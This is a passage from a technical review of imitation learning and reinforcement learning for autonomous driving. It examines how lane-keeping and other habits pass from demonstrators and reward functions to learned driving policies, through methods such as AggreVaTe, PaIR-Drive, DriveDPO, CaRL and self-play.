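2. Try out some action, such as a lane change.
3. Hand over to the demonstrator for the rest of the drive and add up the cost.
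4. Store the situation, the action and the total with all the earlier ones.
5. Train a new policy to choose actions with a low total.

An exact formula relates these totals to the learner's performance over a drive of $T$ decisions:

$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^*)=T\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi}\big[Q^*(s,\pi(s))-Q^*(s,\pi^*(s))\big].$$

The average is over the situations in the learner's own drives. If it is negative, the learner has a lower total cost than the demonstrator. So the learner can improve on the demonstrator wherever a different action would lead to a lower cost if the demonstrator drove from then on.

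That condition matters a lot for lane habits. For example, a script might use MOBIL's lane-change rule with a threshold of 0.1 m/s², a politeness factor of zero and a bias towards the right lane. The car's desired speed is 15 m/s, but it has settled 40 m behind a lorry doing 12.5 m/s in the right lane. The left lane is empty. With the constants used earlier, moving left would gain the car 0.52 m/s² of acceleration, and moving back behind the lorry would lose the same amount.

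The car loses about 10 seconds if it stays behind the lorry for the next minute. If lane changes are instantaneous and each counts as one more second lost, overtaking and returning to the right lane counts as about 3 seconds lost in total, including the time the car needs to speed up.

| Script's bias (m/s²) | Script's own choice in the right lane | What the script does if it takes over in the left lane | Cost if the learner stays right | Cost if the learner moves left |
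|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Overtakes | Passes the lorry | 3 | 3 |
| 0.5 | Stays | Passes the lorry | 10 | 3 |
| 0.8 | Stays | Steers back behind the lorry | 10 | 12 |

With a bias of 0.5, the script needs a gain of more than 0.6 to move left, so it never overtakes by itself. But it moves back right only if it loses less than 0.4, so once the learner has put the car in the left lane, the script drives it past the lorry, and the learner learns that moving left increases the reward.

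With a bias of 0.8, the script accepts a loss of up to 0.7 to get back to the right. It undoes the learner's lane change at once, so the learner experiences only two wasted manoeuvres and comes to rate staying behind the lorry as best. In this example the method corrects only biases between about 0.42 and 0.62, because the script still overtakes when its bias is weaker, and stronger biases carry over to the learner.

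One possible fix is to let the learner drive after the trial action, as in a variant Ross and Bagnell describe. The demonstrator's drives can still supply the starting situations. If the learner has learned to stay in the left lane until it is past the lorry, moving left now leads to a higher reward. But it needs practice in the left lane to learn this, and the script's drives don't start it there. The guarantee for this variant weakens as the situations the better policy encounters differ more from those in which training starts.

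The demonstrator's cost-to-go can also be too optimistic for the learner. Suppose two roads lead to the goal, a short one between two cliffs and a long safe one. A skilled demonstrator takes the short road without trouble, so its cost-to-go favours that road. A learner that steers less well and follows this cost-to-go eventually falls off, although it could have managed the long road. PDM-Lite's narrow clearances could mislead a learner in the same way, since PDM-Lite can squeeze past an obstacle without a penalty.

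AggreVaTe also collects data slowly. Trying one action may take a whole drive and gives a single number, whereas DAgger gets a label at every moment of the drive. Ross and Bagnell suggest using DAgger to reach a reasonable policy and AggreVaTe only to refine it.

### A rough overtaking rule as a guide

Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't depend on how well the demonstrator would carry on, because the learner drives to the end and collects the reward itself. Its problem is finding good manoeuvres. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025) built a highway scenario around this problem in *Bootstrapping Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Policies for Autonomous Driving*. The car comes up behind two slow vehicles, one about 15 m ahead and the other 4 to 7 m ahead. It can escape by slowing down and changing lanes through the gap behind. For several steps this only lowers the reward, so a learner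 that explores at random tends to end up following the slow traffic.

The guide is a simple hand-written overtaking rule. It picks the highest of five set speeds that is still below both vehicles' speeds, and changes lanes when a distance formula allows it. It doesn't check for traffic from behind, because the scenario has none. The rule always escapes, though slowly.

Training uses the rule in two ways. One is a penalty for departing from it. The learner maximises

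$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(r_t+\alpha H(\pi)-\xi\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\tilde\pi_{\text{rule}})\big)\Big],$$

where $r_t$ is the driving reward, $H$ rewards randomness and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the learner's choice of action differs from the rule's. The car has nine possible actions. So that the penalty is never infinite, $\tilde\pi_{\text{rule}}$ gives the rule's choice a probability of 90% and each of the other eight 1.25%.

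The divergence is 0.11 for a learner that always follows the rule and 4.4 for one that never does. The factor $\xi$ starts at 2, so ignoring the rule brings a penalty of almost 9 per step, while the driving reward is never more than about 1. This strongly discourages the learner from departing from the rule at the start. But $\xi$ is tied to $\alpha$ and shrinks as $\alpha$ falls, which lets the learner depart from the rule later in training.

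The rule also supplies 200 recorded drives. Their share of the training samples starts at 60% and falls to zero over the first 1,000 drives. The researchers add a bonus of 2 to the reward for each recorded action, which worked better than directly forcing the learner to value those actions more highly.

| Method | Escapes the trap | Reward | Average speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking rule | 100% | 24.7 ± 0.4 | 11.5 |
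| GAIL, copying the rule | 0% | 22.4 ± 3.3 | 10.0 |
| Reinforcement learning on the recordings alone | 0% | 23.1 ± 0.2 | 10.0 |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 0% | 21.3 ± 7.4 | 10.5 |
| With the penalty only | 0% | 26.8 ± 0.9 | 10.9 |
| With the recorded drives only | 100% | 36.7 ± 9.7 | 12.1 |
| With both | 100% | 44.9 ± 12.6 | 12.6 |

The recorded drives matter most, since no method trained without them learned to escape. Adding the penalty raised the reward further and cut the collision rate from 5% to zero, but the spread is so large that the extra reward could partly be luck. In the tests, the penalty alone did better than plain reinforcement learning on at least reward and speed, although Zhang and colleagues write that it did worse.

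The learner trained with both earned 82% more reward than the rule, but drove only 9% faster and got only 7% farther. The reward for speed rises slowly to 0.2 at 12.5 m/s and then steeply to 1 at 15 m/s, so a small increase in speed above 12.5 m/s raises the reward a lot. Reward alone is also a misleading way to rank these drivers, because the learner with only the penalty earned more than the rule even though it never escaped the traffic and the rule did.

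GAIL's failure is puzzling because every recorded drive escaped the trap, so a faithful copy would have escaped too. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the rule's driving had too little variety for GAIL to learn from. They didn't test plain behaviour cloning, which might well have escaped. They also didn't measure whether the best learner kept any of the rule's habits, such as how far it drops back before changing lanes. They tested in the same scenario they trained in.

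*Learning to Drive Using Sparse Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (Han and Yilmaz, 2022) describes an older method that always blends the learner's commands with those of a script, CARLA's autopilot. It takes the autopilot's commands only every 5 m or so and gives more weight to whichever source is less uncertain. If the learner's variance is a ninth of the script's, the learner supplies 90% of the steering angle and the script 10%. The blend beat the autopilot limited to these sparse commands on all four routes, with rewards of 12.0 to 15.5 against 8.7 to 14.4, but the full autopilot scored 14.2 to 17.4. The full autopilot's higher scores are partly built in, because the reward measures how closely the car keeps to a path from CARLA's own planner.

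### Rewards on top of human driving

Human driving also contains faults that a reward can detect. NAVSIM, the benchmark of recorded real-world scenes, includes a driver in Singapore on the wrong side of the road and one in Las Vegas who turns left against the traffic light. The usual approach trains one network by imitation and then adjusts it with a reward, but the network can forget what it learned or remain stuck close to its original behavior. *Fine-tuning is Not Enough* (Lian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead presents PaIR-Drive, which trains an imitation network and a correcting network side by side.

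The correcting network starts from the human's recorded path and branches out into a tree of alternatives, such as further left, further right, faster or slower. A simulator scores each complete path. Training then makes a path more likely if its reward $r_i$ is above the average of its group of 15, using

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)} .$$

When the car drives, there is no human path to start from, so the copying network's path takes its place. A third network, trained to predict the simulator's score, picks the final plan.

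Lian and colleagues collected the test scenes in which the human driver scored below 80 out of 100, and let the correcting network work on the human's own path:

| Measure | Human | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys traffic lights | 70.4 | 77.5 |
| Drives in the right direction | 97.0 | 98.3 |
| Keeps to the lane | 46.2 | 66.5 |
| Makes progress | 83.2 | 84.2 |
| Comfort from one plan to the next | 56.6 | 49.3 |
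| Overall score | 50.0 | 60.8 |

Lane keeping improved most, but it has little weight in the overall score. The scores for traffic lights and driving direction multiply the whole score, and they account for about four fifths of the gain, by a rough calculation from these averages. So most of the improvement came from correcting clear faults.

Some improvement was to be expected, though, because the researchers chose scenes where the humans scored badly and trained the network on much the same score. Across all test scenes, the score rose only from 90.3 to 91.9. The system was also given the human's actual path, so this tests how well it corrects a human's driving rather than how well it drives by itself.

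The results without a human path are more useful. On the older version of the score, PaIR-Drive raised a TransFuser model from 84.0 to 89.7, compared with 87.9 for ordinary fine-tuning with a reward. It raised another model, DiffusionDrive, from 88.1 to 91.2. Comfort fell in both cases, from 100 to 93 or 94.

It isn't clear how much of the 3.1-point gain comes from the correcting network. Letting the scoring network choose among DiffusionDrive's own plans gives 90.2, which accounts for 2.1 points. Lian and colleagues argue that the scorer isn't decisive because the full system reaches 94.0, but elsewhere they report that figure for the best of six attempts. Unless the 90.2 also comes from six attempts, the fair comparison is with the full system's 91.2.

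Other systems mix the reward with closeness to the human. Shang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DriveDPO*, compare each candidate path with the human's, score its safety and progress, and train the network towards probabilities proportional to

$$\text{Sim}^{\,w_1}\times\text{Score}^{\,w_2}.$$

Further training on pairs of paths then teaches the model to prefer a good path over one that looks human but is unsafe. This works well against unsafe paths that closely resemble the human one, but much less well against a demonstrator's habit, such as driving in the right lane. If the usual right-lane path has a similarity of 0.8 and a score of 0.8, and the middle-lane path has a similarity of 0.2 and a perfect score of 1, the right-lane path still gets 76% of the probability when both exponents are 1. With the similarity exponent kept at 1, the score's exponent would have to be above 6 for the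 middle-lane path to become more likely.

Reinforcement learning can also be used purely to imitate. *DriveMLP* (Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) rewards the learner only for staying close to the recorded human's position and speed, and ends the drive with a penalty if the learner crashes, leaves the road or strays too far. On a nuPlan benchmark with reactive traffic, the same network scored 32.4 after behaviour cloning and 86.5 after this training. It improved because it practised in the situations its own driving led to. The target is still the human's path, so if the human always kept right, the learner would be rewarded for keeping right.

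In *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) use the demonstrator more sparingly. A person or a rule-based program takes over only when the learner's model predicts danger or is very uncertain, and the learner copies the driving from those stretches. The learner could still pick up the demonstrator's emergency braking habits, but it would have fewer chances to pick up an everyday lane preference.

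### Rewards without demonstrations

The most direct way to avoid inheriting a habit is to have no demonstrator. *CaRL* trains a planner with the reward

$$r_t=RC_t\prod_i p_{i,t}-T ,$$

where $RC_t$ is the percentage of the route the car completes in that step. The factors $p_{i,t}$ are 1 in normal driving and lower during minor offences such as speeding. A collision or another major infraction ends the drive, and $T$ is a small final penalty for collisions and red lights. Nothing in the formula refers to what a scripted driver would have done.

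Most earlier rewards for driving relied on a demonstrator. Roach's reward, for example, compares the car's speed, position and heading with "desired" values from hand-written rules. *CaRL* argues that this limits performance, because it rewards the learner for matching the rules' decisions as though they were the best possible.

The simpler reward gives the learner less help, and at first its driving score on Longest6 v2 was 21, against 34 for Roach's reward. With four times as much driving for each round of updates, the simpler reward reached 38, while Roach's fell to 2 because the learner mostly did not drive. Scaling up to 300 million samples, which took a week on eight GPUs, raised the simpler reward's score to 64.

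That is still below PDM-Lite's 73 and the 74.7 that PlanT 2.0 later reached by copying PDM-Lite, so on this benchmark the best imitator now outscores the best planner trained without demonstrations. But *CaRL* did avoid PDM-Lite's habit of driving slowly. It drove 31% faster on average and received less than a quarter as many penalties for slow driving. On nuPlan's reactive benchmark it scored 90.6, four points more than DriveMLP, which imitates human paths, but less than the 92.1 scored by a rule-based planner.

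Self-play takes this further by filling the road with copies of the learner. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025), one policy controls up to 64 cars at once, and each car has its own reward. The surrounding traffic improves along with the policy and produces dangerous encounters that are very rare in human recordings. The best-known system, Gigaflow, drove more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents, according to *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026). That paper describes an attempt to reproduce Gigaflow with open software, for eventual use in the Estonian city of Tartu, but the reproduction did not reach that level.

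Gigaflow's figure is hard to compare with human crash rates because Gigaflow drove among copies of itself rather than among people. American drivers have roughly one police-reported crash every 800,000 km, or one every 24,800 km in a difficult city like San Francisco.

Some habits are worth inheriting from a demonstrator. Two cars meeting on a narrow road can pass equally safely if both move right or both move left. A reward for progress without collisions doesn't distinguish between the two, so self-play may settle on either. The policy then works with copies of itself but fails with people who learned the other convention. *SPACeR* (2025) names this divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads, and adds a reward for behaving as a large model of human driving would predict.

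It may not take much human data. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) compares self-play with and without a small set of human demonstrations. These are the scores in traffic controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model, with the share of at-fault collisions in brackets:

| Number of maps | No human data | 30 minutes | 3 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.30 (43%) | 0.43 (33%) | 0.37 (37%) |
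| 100 | 0.58 (29%) | 0.66 (17%) | 0.63 (22%) |

Half an hour of human driving data helped more than three hours did, and more maps helped more than either. With 1,000 maps and no human data, the score was 0.84 and the at-fault rate was about 6%. These numbers measure safety and progress, not which human habits the policy learned from the half hour of driving.

Self-play from camera images is even harder, because the networks are large and need too much experience to train with ordinary reinforcement learning. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) therefore trains them with a version of DAgger. At this stage the learner has a demonstrator again, so it can pick up any biases in the labels.

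### Biases in the reward

A reward can also favor certain lanes, as MOBIL's lane bias does. Highway-env, the simulator that Zhang and colleagues used, can give a bonus for driving in the right-hand lanes. Suppose the bonus is 0.1 in the rightmost lane and zero in the leftmost, and the reward for speed rises by 0.4 between 20 and 30 m/s. A learner will then drive up to 2.5 m/s slower to stay in the rightmost lane.

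The effect may be stronger than that of copying. A learner that clones an 80% preference for the right lane will choose that lane about 80% of the time if it samples its actions. Reinforcement learning maximizes total reward, so on an empty road, where all lanes are equally fast, even a tiny bonus for the right lane keeps the car there all the time.

Bonuses for staying in the middle of a lane are more common, and their effect depends on their size. In Zhang and colleagues' reward, centring adds at most 0.03 per step, while speeding up from 12.5 to 15 m/s adds 0.75. Losing the centring bonus for ten steps during a lane change therefore lowers the reward by at most 0.3, less than half of what one step at the higher speed adds. The bonus also depends on the distance to the centre of any lane, not a particular one, so it mainly discourages straddling.

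The reward in *PlanRL*, which trains a demonstrator for CARLA, subtracts half a point per step for every metre between the car and the centre of its planned route. One lane over, at 3.5 m, the car loses 1.75 points per step, and the speed term adds at most 1. A car driving at the ideal speed in the next lane therefore gets −0.75, which is worse than the 0 it would get for standing still in its own lane on a clear road. The ideal speed also drops when there is a vehicle ahead, so the car loses little by following a lorry. This reward is reasonable for a program whose job is to follow a route, but a learner that copies the demonstrator will see hardly any voluntary overtaking.

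Some biases in a reward are much harder to foresee. *CaRL* found that learners trained with Roach's reward sometimes waited at green lights, which no demonstrator had done. At a red light the desired speed is zero, so a stationary car collects the full reward for speed at every step. Lights in CARLA stay red for a long time and green only briefly, so a car that waits through a green light loses a little reward and then collects the full amount again. Most of the learners eventually stopped doing this, but they still approached green lights more slowly than usual, apparently to increase their chance of stopping at the next red.

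*CaRL* rewards what the car should achieve rather than how it should drive. Route completion cannot exceed 100%, so the car gains nothing by waiting. The best policy under this reward is also nearly the same as the best policy under the driving score, so any bias in the score becomes a bias in the policy. That seems reasonable when the score is what people care about, but less so for comfort, for which the researchers had no human reference values in CARLA and set wide limits.

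A reward, like a script, is also easier to inspect than a person. An engineer can set the right-lane bonus to zero, retrain, and see whether the car still favors the right lane. But repeating *CaRL*'s full training takes a week, whereas changing a script takes only new recordings and another round of cloning.

Engineers need the right-lane bonus where the law requires drivers to keep right. Without it, a reward for speed and safety gives a car on an empty motorway no reason to leave the middle lane.
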